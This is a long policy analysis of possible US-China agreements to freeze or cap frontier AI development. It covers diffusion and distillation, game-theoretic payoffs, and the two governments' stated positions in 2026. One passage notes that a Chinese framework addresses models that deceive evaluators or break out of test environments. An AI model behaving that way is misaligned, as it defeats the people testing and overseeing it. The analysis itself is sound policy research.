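A freeze in place stops the leader's progress, the follower's research, and diffusion. Gan's mutual pause is a freeze of this kind because each country stops both developing and adopting capability-enhancing methods. The gap stays at 20 points as long as both comply, but as stocks of compute grow, a secret advance would need less time to close it.

A common ceiling at 100 stops only the leader at first, so for the first year it affects the gap as if the leader had decided to stop alone. Under the ceiling, however, the follower must also stop when it reaches 100. A leader that signed such an agreement would give up its six-month lead, over about twelve months, in return for a promise that its rival would not overtake it.

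In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that something similar can happen without a treaty. They model two companies that both lose their profits if AI causes a disaster. When the risk is high enough, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either its rival or safety research catches up. The follower races for as long as it is behind, which is harmless in this model because only the most advanced system creates risk. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but Gan's assumption that each country's AI is dangerous in itself seems more realistic for two governments with separate programmes.

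The outcome is less obvious for a treaty that bans large training runs and leaves research and diffusion alone. Suppose the ban cuts each side's own progress to a share *k* of its former speed and diffusion to a share *j*. Since the follower was keeping pace before the treaty, Gan's formula for G* implies that the gap will settle at k/j times its original size. If own progress falls to a quarter and diffusion continues as before, the gap shrinks from 20 points towards 5. If the treaty slows diffusion more than own progress, the gap grows.

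| Agreement | Gap after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Freeze in place, but the follower goes on copying | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Common ceiling at 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Own progress at a quarter speed, diffusion unrestricted | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Own progress at a quarter speed, diffusion cut to an eighth | 22 | 24 | 27 |

These figures use the simple version of the model with a δ of 13%, and the cuts to a quarter and an eighth are only illustrations. But they show that small differences in a treaty's wording can change what happens to the gap. "Neither party shall train a system more capable than the best one now in existence" sets a common ceiling, which closes the gap. "Neither party shall make its own best system more capable" is a freeze in place, which preserves it. A treaty that mentions only FLOP could close, preserve or even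 widen the gap.

A real ban on large runs would probably slow the leader more than the follower. The leader's main advantage is compute, and the ban would prevent it from using that advantage in a single large run. If the ban cut the leader's speed by more than four-fifths and barely slowed the follower's own research, the follower would eventually overtake the leader.

A ban on training might also reduce diffusion, since a follower often needs large runs of its own to use what it learns. Distillation is an exception, because it can take far less compute than even MIRI's strict draft treaty would ban.

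The second row of the table is probably the most relevant to an agreement without inspections. In that case, both governments stop their large training runs and their research, but Chinese companies continue to learn from American models and papers. The gap then halves about every five months. Preserving the gap therefore depends on a ban on copying, which the United States could check only partly, through its own companies' customer records.

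### How much of China's progress comes from diffusion?

The twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's model is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, which put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are the group's judgements, and it published no calculation behind the catch-up estimate. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. The model implies that diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured this.

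The result is also sensitive to the lag. In the simple version, with the catch-up time held at twelve months, Gan finds a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. The same formula gives a share of about 70% to 45% for the lag of seven to nine months estimated for the end of 2026.

scaling01 reported a similar ratio between lag and catch-up time in July. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about five months behind the American frontier, but trends suggested that Chinese models would need nine to eleven months from April to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is weak support for Gan, because the forecast assumed that American companies would keep moving and so keep providing material to copy. The longer figure mostly reflects how big an advance Mythos was.

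Comparing the two countries' compute gives a more useful check. In Gan's calibration, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. If the leading American labs have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, as IFP estimates, the figure is about 6%. Under Gan's square-root rule, Chinese labs would then do their own research at 25% of the American speed, instead of 13%. In a similar case that Gan works out, at 27%, the diffusion share falls to 61% and a follower six months behind catches up in 9.1 months.

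If about 60% is right, a lag of seven to nine months gives a catch-up time of roughly 11 to 14 months. "About a year" is therefore still a reasonable estimate, even though diffusion matters less than Gan's calibration implies. However, this assumes that the square-root rule holds and that both countries use their compute equally well.

People who closely follow the training of Chinese models are sceptical of high estimates, at least for distillation. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that a frontier model's answers give a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but considers distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

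Lambert's *How distillation is used today* explains that in distillation, developers collect around a million prompts with high-quality answers and train their model to imitate them, usually before reinforcement learning. Many more steps follow, and they account for a growing part of the final performance. Lambert also thinks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and notes that the best teacher model is often smaller than the strongest one available. If Chinese companies can learn equally well from openly available models, part of what looks like diffusion from the leader would continue even if American companies cut off access.

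Distillation seems to help most when a company enters an unfamiliar field. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes very uneven benefits, with large gains for developers that have no training process of their own. Neither Beren nor Lambert measures the overall effect, and we can infer little from their arguments about the other forms of diffusion. A Chinese lab also benefits from the leader's work when it uses an American algorithm from a published paper or hires someone who knows an unpublished one. Measuring those channels directly would do more to determine the size of δ than further argument about distillation.

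Diffusion may also close the gap in test scores faster than the gap in practical ability. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a model that imitates the behaviour of one trained by reinforcement learning does much worse on long tasks, even when its benchmark scores come close. A White House memorandum of April 2026 made a similar claim about distilled models. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true and pointed to GLM-5.1's abilities in cybersecurity. But three months later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the best recent models in that field. A single δ for all abilities is a simplification. Under a common ceiling based on benchmarks, the follower might have to stop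 while still behind on harder work.

Economic history suggests much slower diffusion. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leader and a follower in a similar way and draws on studies of how quickly research investments lose their value. The fastest diffusion it considers closes a gap at a rate of 30% a year, which halves the gap in a little over two years, compared with six and a half months at Gan's rate. Gan's figure is probably closer to the truth for frontier AI, because Sytsma describes the technology of whole economies, and a developer can copy an AI model's behaviour far more quickly than a country can copy an industry.

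Sytsma also considers whether the gap could widen itself, because the leader can use its better AI to do better research. At the upper end of the range, a gap would double in about 17 months. That figure rests on rough assumptions, including that only the leader has automated its AI research. But this effect would still occur under a treaty that banned large training runs and let existing models work on new algorithms. The leader's models would be better at that work, which could offset some or all of what the follower gained by copying.

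## Could the trailing side gain while staying behind?

A follower that signs a freeze in place agrees to stay second for as long as the freeze lasts. It can still gain if it expects to fall further behind in a continued race, though the race could also leave it level with the leader or ahead. On the 100-point scale used earlier, a freeze holds the gap at 20 points. A follower that expects to be 40 points behind after three more years of racing gains by signing, even before it counts the dangers and costs of the race. If it expects to be only 5 points behind by then, it needs another reason to sign.

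Even without a freeze, companies may not race at full speed. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that OpenAI temporarily suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026, and that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. If American companies slow down anyway, China has less reason to restrain its own development in exchange.

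### If the gap would otherwise grow

The main reason to expect a wider gap is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. The country with better models and about sixteen times the compute to run them should gain more from this than its rival. In Sytsma's upper estimate, such a gap doubles in about 17 months.

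American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk also reports that OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American advances at all. A freeze signed at the end of 2026 would hold the gap at seven to nine months of American progress, so it might keep China from falling roughly another half-year behind.

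The record since 2023 gives less support to this forecast. China's lag has stayed between four and fourteen months despite the American advantage in compute, and copying becomes more useful as a gap widens. Chinese labs may also benefit from the acceleration. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have copied most and trail least in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had conducted about 16 million exchanges with its models. About 13 million of these came from MiniMax, whose campaign focused on agentic coding.

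Still, an average that starts in 2023 barely reflects an acceleration that began in mid-2026, or defences that are even newer. A widening gap seems more likely now than it did a year ago. But Anthropic itself expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards, so Chinese planners could reasonably bet that the gap won't widen.

McGuire rests the political case for an agreement on what Beijing believes. If Beijing saw a wide and rapidly growing gap, and regarded existing American AI as a profound threat to its security, it would probably want to negotiate even modest limits on the United States. It would have little leverage over the terms, but it would get some restraint on the systems that worried it most. As long as it expects to catch up, it has no reason to negotiate such limits, because a meaningful one would also stop it from closing the gap. McGuire believes China thinks it can close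 an eight-month gap. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he still held this view after the two countries' summit in late September.

McGuire would therefore tighten export controls until the lead reached 18 or 24 months, and only then expect an effective agreement. This is a problem for a freeze in place, because by the time China accepted that it was falling behind, the freeze would lock in a gap two or three times as long. A follower that trusted the forecast would do better to sign early, but McGuire's argument implies that it is least likely to believe the forecast then.

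A growing gap might also push Beijing towards risky moves instead of negotiation. In *AI Race*, an article from the GPT-4 period, Prasad and Welch discuss "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never pressure on leaders who think their country's position is getting worse. One of their examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they expected to become more dependent on it. Prasad and Welch conclude that a larger American lead in AI would deter China from risky moves, such as an attack on Taiwan, but the Japanese example seems to fit the opposite conclusion at least as well.

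### Shared danger

A follower would suffer from an AI catastrophe even if the leader caused it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Their formulas imply that both states always do better if both pause than if both race, because the danger disappears and each keeps the same chance of eventually winning.

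That is a reason to prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If the leader has already paused, whether the follower would pause too depends on how much it fears catastrophe. Suppose that the winner takes everything, and that the leader would win three times out of four if both sides behaved alike. With the low uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues assume in one of their main cases, the leader prefers to pause once a catastrophe is about 0.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The follower's threshold is about 2.9, because it could overtake a leader that pauses. When the two sides are evenly matched, both thresholds are about 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and the follower races.

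Gan's simulations show the same difficulty. They start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries go at full speed. If both pause for twelve months and continue safety research, it falls to 27%. If only the leader pauses, it falls to 29%, because the follower spends those months below the level at which AI becomes dangerous in the model. So the follower could get nearly all of the protection without pausing, and it would also catch up. Fear of catastrophe gives the follower a strong reason to want the leader to pause, but a weaker reason to pause itself, unless the leader won't pause alone.

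Longer pauses do require the follower to pause too. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead halfway through. But the 7% figure assumes that the danger ends as soon as one country completes its programme. If the other country also completes its programme, the same joint pause reduces the risk much less, from 99% in a race to 79%.

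None of this will persuade a government that doesn't believe in the danger. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that China's leaders did not really believe in superintelligence, since they seemed relaxed about American models being one or two years ahead. That may already be out of date, as the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Even so, a government can worry about incidents without fearing AI enough to justify stopping.

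### The cost of racing

Saving money is a weaker reason to freeze for the follower than for the leader. The sums are large, and Roussel and colleagues cite a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. But a follower can race cheaply. ChinaTalk explains that specialised training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning often sell for far less a few months after the leading labs have bought them, so a lab that waits gets much the same training for less money.

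A training freeze would also save companies only part of what they spend, because they would still need data centres to serve their customers. China has economic reasons to keep spending on data centres. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that China's 2025 AI+ plan describes AI as a powerful engine of economic development. It also notes that leading Chinese developers focus less than American ones on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks).

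### Time to catch up elsewhere

That emphasis on use underlies another argument for signing. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. It expects to need ten years to catch up in chips and accepts that its models will trail in the meantime. It hopes to compensate by putting AI into robots, drones, factories and weapons faster than the United States does.

Astral Codex Ten's objection to this strategy is that American models might reach superintelligence first, after which an advantage in drones would count for little. A freeze would prevent that by suspending the race to build more capable models, where China is weaker, while competition continued in the area where Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best. Price would also matter more, because no company could win customers with a more capable new model. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about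 China-US AI cooperation* (2026) puts the price of a million output tokens at $3.96 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, who names China's large market, industrial system and range of applications as the country's strengths.

How much China would gain from extra time is uncertain. Qian warns that many claims about Chinese advantages in AI are based on government ambitions rather than achievements. Wide use of AI also takes many chips, and China has far fewer of them. Its abundant electricity helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for its lack of advanced ones. A three-year freeze would end long before a ten-year chip programme produced results, and a stricter treaty could obstruct that programme. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would restrict research on designing and making better AI chips.

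A freeze might at least ease the American export controls. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post suggested that after a deal, both countries could govern computing power on equal terms, replacing the controls Washington now imposes by itself. This would benefit China greatly, perhaps more than the freeze itself. But the Americans most interested in talks want to keep export controls separate. McGuire would exclude them from any dialogue, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line" on them.

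### What the follower would give up

What the follower gives up by freezing depends partly on the kind of race it is leaving. Prasad and Welch distinguish between definite races, which have a finish line and an irreversible result, and indefinite ones, in which relative position always matters and a loser can recover. If AI development leads to one decisive breakthrough, a follower loses little by being second before then, and a freeze spares it a probable final defeat. If AI is more like the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, their example of an indefinite race, a freeze deprives the follower of its chance to recover.

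How long the trailing side would stay in second place also matters. Gan's main example is a 36-month pause. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A few years in second place are easier to accept than permanent inferiority. However, the leader would resume from a higher level, and a successful freeze would be hard to end.

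The leader's work may account for about 60% of the follower's progress, but while both sides race, this diffusion mainly helps the follower keep up. China has absorbed American methods for years and is still at least half a year behind. When both sides stop, the follower no longer needs diffusion to hold its position. Diffusion closes the gap only if the leader slows down or stops while the follower keeps learning, and the follower gives up that chance by agreeing to a freeze in place. The loss is considerable if the follower expects American companies to slow down without a treaty.

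A harder objection is that a freeze would give the leader more time to exploit its lead. In a race, a Chinese company matches each new American model after seven to nine months, so any military or commercial use that depends on the gap soon loses its value. A three-year freeze would hold the gap in place. American agencies could plan cyber operations around it, and American companies could build products on it, without worrying that a Chinese model would soon be as good. McGuire calls modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, which suggests that a lasting gap could be uncomfortable for the follower. But the follower would at least know what it had to defend against and could spend those years preparing its networks, whereas in a race the threat keeps changing.

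Finally, the stronger side might write the terms. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see even American calls for a slowdown as a means of containing China. A freeze that left export controls unchanged would give them some grounds for suspicion, because both countries would stop training but only China would have trouble buying chips for when training resumed.

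### Gan's four payoffs

Gan combines several of these considerations in a small game. Each country values survival at Y, apart from any power it holds, and full strategic control at a further Z. Its share of control when neither side gains a decisive advantage is χ (chi). Advancing costs c and pausing costs d. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if both countries pause, p₁ if one advances and p₂ if both do, and a catastrophe wipes out both Y and Z. Each country then has four possible payoffs:

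| Outcome | What happens | Formula | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Both countries pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| Breakout | It advances and the rival does not respond | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Contested race | Both countries advance | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| Waiting | It pauses while the rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

The baseline sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at 0.5. The chance of catastrophe is 10% under cooperation, 20% under breakout and 40% in a contested race. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2, or 2.5, which is 1.5 more than the contested race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and lower costs for 0.6. Breakout has the highest payoff, so the agreement also has to deter cheating.

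Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the result only illustrates how the considerations fit together. The follower's gain also comes partly from assuming that χ is the same under cooperation as in a contested race, so that a country never gives up any control by pausing. Gan tries a version in which the leader holds 60% of control, and the follower is still better off by about 1.4 if both pause. The model by Roussel and colleagues similarly gives each side the same chance of winning whether both race or both pause. But a Chinese government that expects to catch up would object to a freeze because it expects more control after a race.

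### How small a share would be worth accepting?

The following illustration is this reference's own. It replaces χ with two numbers: the follower's share of control under a freeze, s, and its share after a race, r. With all of Gan's other values, the payoffs are:

Freeze: 0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2

Race: 0.6 × (1 + 4r) − 0.8

A follower should accept the freeze if s, the share of control the freeze leaves it with, is at least 2r/3 − 0.25, where r is the share it expects after a race. If it expects half of the control after a race (r = 0.5), it should accept a freeze that leaves it with as little as a twelfth. If it expects less than 0.375, it should accept a freeze that leaves it with no control.

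Those surprising answers come from Gan's assumptions about danger and cost. In general, the freeze pays if:

s ≥ [(1 − p₂)rZ − (p₂ − p₀)Y − (c − d)] / [(1 − p₀)Z]

If a race adds no danger and no cost, then p₂ equals p₀ and c equals d, and the condition simplifies to s ≥ r. The follower then signs only if the freeze gives it at least as much control as the race would. The table shows some cases in between. Its last column gives the largest post-race share the follower should be willing to give up if a freeze would leave it with 30% of control.

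| What a race adds, compared with a freeze | Smallest acceptable s if r = 0.5 | Largest r worth forgoing if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points of risk and a cost of 0.6 (Gan's values) | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 30 points of risk, no cost | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| No risk, a cost of 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 5 points of risk, no cost | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Two officials in Beijing who disagree only about the danger of racing could give opposite advice on a freeze. Suppose both think that a freeze would leave China with 30% of control and a race with 50%. An official who believes racing raises the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points should advise signing, even if racing costs nothing extra, while one who puts the increase at 5 points should advise against it.

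Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters just as much when the danger seems small. With 5 extra percentage points of risk and no extra cost, the follower should sign if it expects to fall to 20% of control in a race, and refuse if it expects to rise to 40%. This example illustrates McGuire's argument, but the argument is incomplete because a follower sufficiently afraid of AI would sign even while catching up. In the dangerous scenario behind Gan's simulations, the risk is 80% in a race and 2.3% in a 36-month joint pause. A follower with Gan's other values should then accept a freeze that left it with no control, even if it were certain to win the race.

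Gan thinks the game's milder risks are closer to how governments see the stakes. Control is also hard to measure, and two governments could disagree about what 30% control means. If China at the end of 2026 had a moderate fear of catastrophe and some hope of catching up, it would fall near the middle of the table, where small changes in either belief reverse the answer.

### Why a leader might accept or refuse

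The leader's calculation uses the same formula with the shares reversed. If r is 0.5 and Gan's other values hold, the leader gains as long as the follower's share under the freeze is below about 0.92, so almost any division of control would make both sides better off. If a race adds only 5 points of risk and no cost, the follower's share has to be between 0.46 and 0.54 for both to gain. If a race adds no risk or cost, one side can gain only at the other's expense.

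Optimism on both sides can rule out a deal. Suppose China expects 70% of control after a race, while the United States expects China to get 10%. With 5 points of added risk, China would want at least 65% under a freeze, and the United States would concede at most 16%. With Gan's values, both would still accept any Chinese share between 22% and 65%.

A leader confident of winning might still accept a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a text on using chips to enforce AI agreements, finds that joining a treaty can be worthwhile even for a side with an 80% chance of winning the race, given plausible values for the prize and the risk. If the leader hesitates, the follower could offer concessions.

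 If the leader hesitates, the follower could offer concessions to make the treaty more attractive.

China's signature would also be valuable in itself to Americans who, like Amodei, want to slow down but not by more than their lead. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A Chinese offer to stop would at least test that objection. It would also give Beijing more leverage than McGuire expects, especially as Americans became more afraid of AI.

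Such an offer would not answer other American objections. In November, Amodei called a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies start from great strength and mainly need to avoid squandering it. A leading side that thinks this way has little reason to stop while it is pulling ahead, which is when McGuire expects the trailing side to become interested in stopping.

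## What have China and the United States said and done?

As of early December 2026, neither government had proposed a freeze in place. The closest idea was "pausing" AI development, which Chinese diplomats have floated, according to *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist. The article gives no details of who would pause or at what level. In September, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. That sounds even closer to a freeze, but he seems to have meant the rules for AI. Within days he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

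The evidence on whether China or the United States would accept a freeze is therefore indirect. Official statements are the most authoritative source, but officials also have more reason than anyone else to posture.

### Washington's official position

In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the Department of Justice to keep watch over the technology. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* notes that neither the United States nor China signed the call.

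Trump has been cool towards a bilateral deal with China as well as a UN regime. After the September summit, he said the United States led by a year or more, well above the seven to nine months the evidence supports, and gave this lead as his reason for keeping China at a distance. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

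Trump became more open to safety rules in November, but he has not offered to slow down. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, provided these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

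Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, argues that the United States must stay ahead because its frontier models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against a mutual freeze, which would also stop Chinese models from improving. Attackers could still find new uses for the models they have, however.

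American policy on chips aims to hold China back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence, and that Bessent sees few Chinese orders for it. Qian infers from the range of such policies that Washington's unstated target for its lead is "the larger, the better". If Qian is right, Washington will always think it too early to freeze both sides where they are, since waiting another year might produce a bigger lead.

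The administration has nevertheless restrained American companies. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the framework that now governs such releases. These measures show that Washington can intervene quickly when a model alarms it. But they apply to the release of finished models, so a company can comply with all of them while training a stronger model.

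### What American companies and their staff want

Support for slowing down is stronger inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI firms signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify a mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but neither introduced a formal pause.

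Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible. Because it specified a verifiable mechanism, its support does not extend to a freeze that relies on outside observation alone.

Amodei attached further conditions in his 12 September essay. He proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each lab, with an employee's access to models during training, and having checkpoints take effect once a model shows specified dangerous abilities. The Indian Express, in an interview with the China technology analyst Poe Zhao, reports that Amodei paired these proposals with blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of model files. Qian quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

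In Gan's terms, these measures would slow both diffusion and the follower's own research, so the leader could slow down without losing its lead. This might reassure Americans who fear a Chinese lead, but it is a worse offer for China than a freeze in place, because China's development would suffer whether or not American companies actually slowed down.

Amodei and Altman both argued for international cooperation at the UN in September, the same week Trump rejected it there. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has since called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A future administration could therefore find some domestic support for a freeze, but the current one has shown little interest.

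### Beijing's official position

In July, Xi said that people must always control AI and that no single country should dominate it. He repeated the first point at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen, where he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He did not propose a limit on how capable AI may become in any of these remarks. His objection to domination by one country is also hard to reconcile with an agreement that would preserve an American lead.

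China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. On 14 September, a spokesman answering a question about Amodei's essay said that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao reads the spokesman's answer as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular pacing mechanism. That seems fair, because the question combined the slowdown with Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security.

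The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A freeze in place would restrict that ability by design.

China took a similar position when the two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. *MAD problem* bases this account on unnamed people familiar with the talks and doesn't include a Chinese version.

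Beijing seems to have relaxed that condition. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI again in New York in September 2026. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the session as part of the regular trade consultations, so Chinese negotiators had other chances to bring up chips.

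Chinese regulators now name many of the dangers that worry American supporters of a slowdown. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published on 14 September, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. Poe Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind those services. Most of these rules would seem not to apply to a lab that kept its best model in-house, so China would need new rules before it could enforce a freeze on its own developers.

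### Chinese advisers, scholars and state media

Some people close to the Chinese government go further than its official statements. At an event in the US Capitol in late April, Xue Lan, who advises the government, and Yi Zeng, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. China's state media were at first sceptical of Anthropic's Mythos, but *MAD problem* reports that they later noted its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities".

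This coverage somewhat weakens the claim that Chinese leaders see AI only as an economic tool, since state media rarely stray far from the official view. But The Economist adds that Chinese talk about Mythos can reflect suspicion that American labs use safety concerns to control AI's development. Alarm about an American model also does not show what China would give up to reduce the danger.

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a more specific post, which many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions. Its first principle was that the two sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. The second was that Washington must prove that any rules also bind American companies, for instance through third-party audits. The post also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could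 cause serious harm.

A general freeze would probably fail the first condition, because it would stop commercial progress along with dangerous progress. A limit on one ability, such as hacking, might meet it. The second condition is more encouraging, because a government that demands audits of American companies would find it somewhat hard to refuse audits of its own companies.

China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 was the country's first to devote a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University, sees the chapter as a sign that Beijing wants to be a principal author of the rules in these fields. Jiang recommends that China and the United States keep nuclear weapons under human control, explore a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command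 systems, and consider banning unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons. These measures would limit military uses of AI, so a state could accept all of them and still train more capable models.

State media also strongly emphasized equality. In early December, Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* argued that American containment had spurred China's development and asked whether Washington was willing to treat China as an equal. It suggested starting with safety testing and joint work against cybercrime. It also quoted Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who thinks it is "just a matter of time" before China might surpass the United States. Anyone who believes that has a reason to reject a freeze while China is still behind.

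### The precedent of nuclear arms control

Chinese strategists were thinking about agreements with a stronger rival long before they were thinking about frontier AI. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traces a decade of Chinese writing on nuclear arms control and finds that many strategists regarded American proposals as a trap that would lock in US superiority. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text, describes arms control as a "struggle", a description McGuire cites.

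The suspicion was easy to understand, because in 2021 China had a little over 200 warheads, compared with about 3,800 for the United States and nearly 4,500 for Russia. Hiim and Trøan concluded that China was unlikely to accept a cap on its arsenal unless the threshold was very high. So China might have accepted a common ceiling far above its own level, but not a freeze at existing levels.

China then kept expanding its nuclear arsenal. By 2023, the US Defense Department estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. If China had frozen its arsenal in 2021, it would have had less than half as many warheads in 2023.

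Three other findings by Hiim and Trøan are relevant to AI. Chinese analysts feared that greater transparency would weaken their deterrent, so inspections might be as unwelcome to Beijing as the limits themselves. They also cared a good deal about American missile defence, and Hiim and Trøan thought Washington might have to negotiate over it to get an agreement. Washington could similarly have to negotiate over chip controls in talks about AI. Finally, the strategists recognised that limits between the United States and Russia could serve China's interests by making nuclear war less likely, so a country that is behind can benefit when stronger powers restrain themselves, as long as it doesn't have to do the same.

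China could tolerate having a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States because a small arsenal can deter a much larger one. The comparison with AI is limited because nobody knows whether a country with weaker AI would be equally safe. That uncertainty could make Beijing either more anxious to limit American AI or more determined to catch up.

### How outside analysts read Beijing

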